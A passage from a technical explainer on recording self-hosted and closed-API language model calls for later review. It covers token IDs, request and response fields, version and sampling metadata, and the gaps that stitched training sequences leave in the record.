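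Similarly, the zero drift that Yang and colleagues report for the trained tokens doesn't mean that the token sequence matches the model's input. When the server re-encoded an earlier reply, their software kept the original in the sequence and left out the re-encoded copy, which is a reasonable choice for training.

The same stitched sequence would be a true record if the software had sent it to the model, as Hugging Face's buffer does. A reader can't tell from the stitched file alone whether this happened, but can check by comparing it with the `prompt_token_ids` that the server returned for each call. It is safer to save every call separately and treat any stitched sequence as a derived copy.

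Joined records can also hide model output. When GLM-4.7 ends its turn with the wrong marker for the next message, Miles overwrites that token in its buffer. Agent Lightning drops repeated calls when it prepares training samples, so if a network failure makes the harness resend a prompt, only the last answer remains. A reviewer would want the earlier answers too, since one of them may have reached the harness and triggered an action.

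### A minimal record for a self-hosted model

For each call, the following is enough to establish what the model received and to investigate why:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Prompt and output token IDs, as the server returned them | They are the model's actual input and output |
| The complete request and response, with tools, options and any error | They show what the harness asked for and what the output parser gave it |
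| Exact versions of the weights, tokenizer, template and server software | The tokenizer decodes the IDs, and the template helps to explain where text came from |
| Generation settings, including the server's defaults | They affect the output without appearing in the prompt |
| Run ID, call number, time, and the call that this one continues or retries | They keep branches and repeated calls apart |
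| Any images or other media | Token IDs don't identify them |

Some of these values aren't in the request. By default, vLLM takes certain sampling settings from a file that comes with the model, so a temperature may apply even when the request leaves that field empty. A request can also supply its own template, which overrides the one on the server. During training, a server may load new weights while the model is still generating an answer. The option `return_weight_versions` labels each stretch of output with the version that produced it.

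A separate copy of the rendered prompt is optional, because anyone with the tokenizer can decode the IDs. For the same reason, the IDs need the same privacy protection as the conversation.

Prime Intellect also recommends that harnesses record each edit to their history, such as a shortened tool result or a corrected tool name, as a separate event. Without that event, a reviewer can find the change by comparing two prompts but may not learn which program made it.

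### The best record for a closed service

OpenAI's public interface returns token counts and log-probabilities but no token IDs, according to Microsoft. With a service like this, the best available record is the exact request that left the developer's systems and the exact response that came back. The developer should capture both on the service's side of any gateway, because a gateway may reorder messages or ignore settings.

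The saved response should include everything outside the message: the request ID, the model name the provider reported, the token usage, any notice of removed reasoning, and encrypted reasoning blocks in their original form. If the provider stores the conversation, the developer also needs a copy of every earlier turn, since a request may contain only the newest message. A few hosts of open-weight models return the rendered prompt on request, and it is worth saving when available.

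This record shows what the application sent and received, but not what text the provider added, where it put the tool definitions, which role tags it used, whether earlier reasoning reached the model, or whether two identical requests produced the same prompt.
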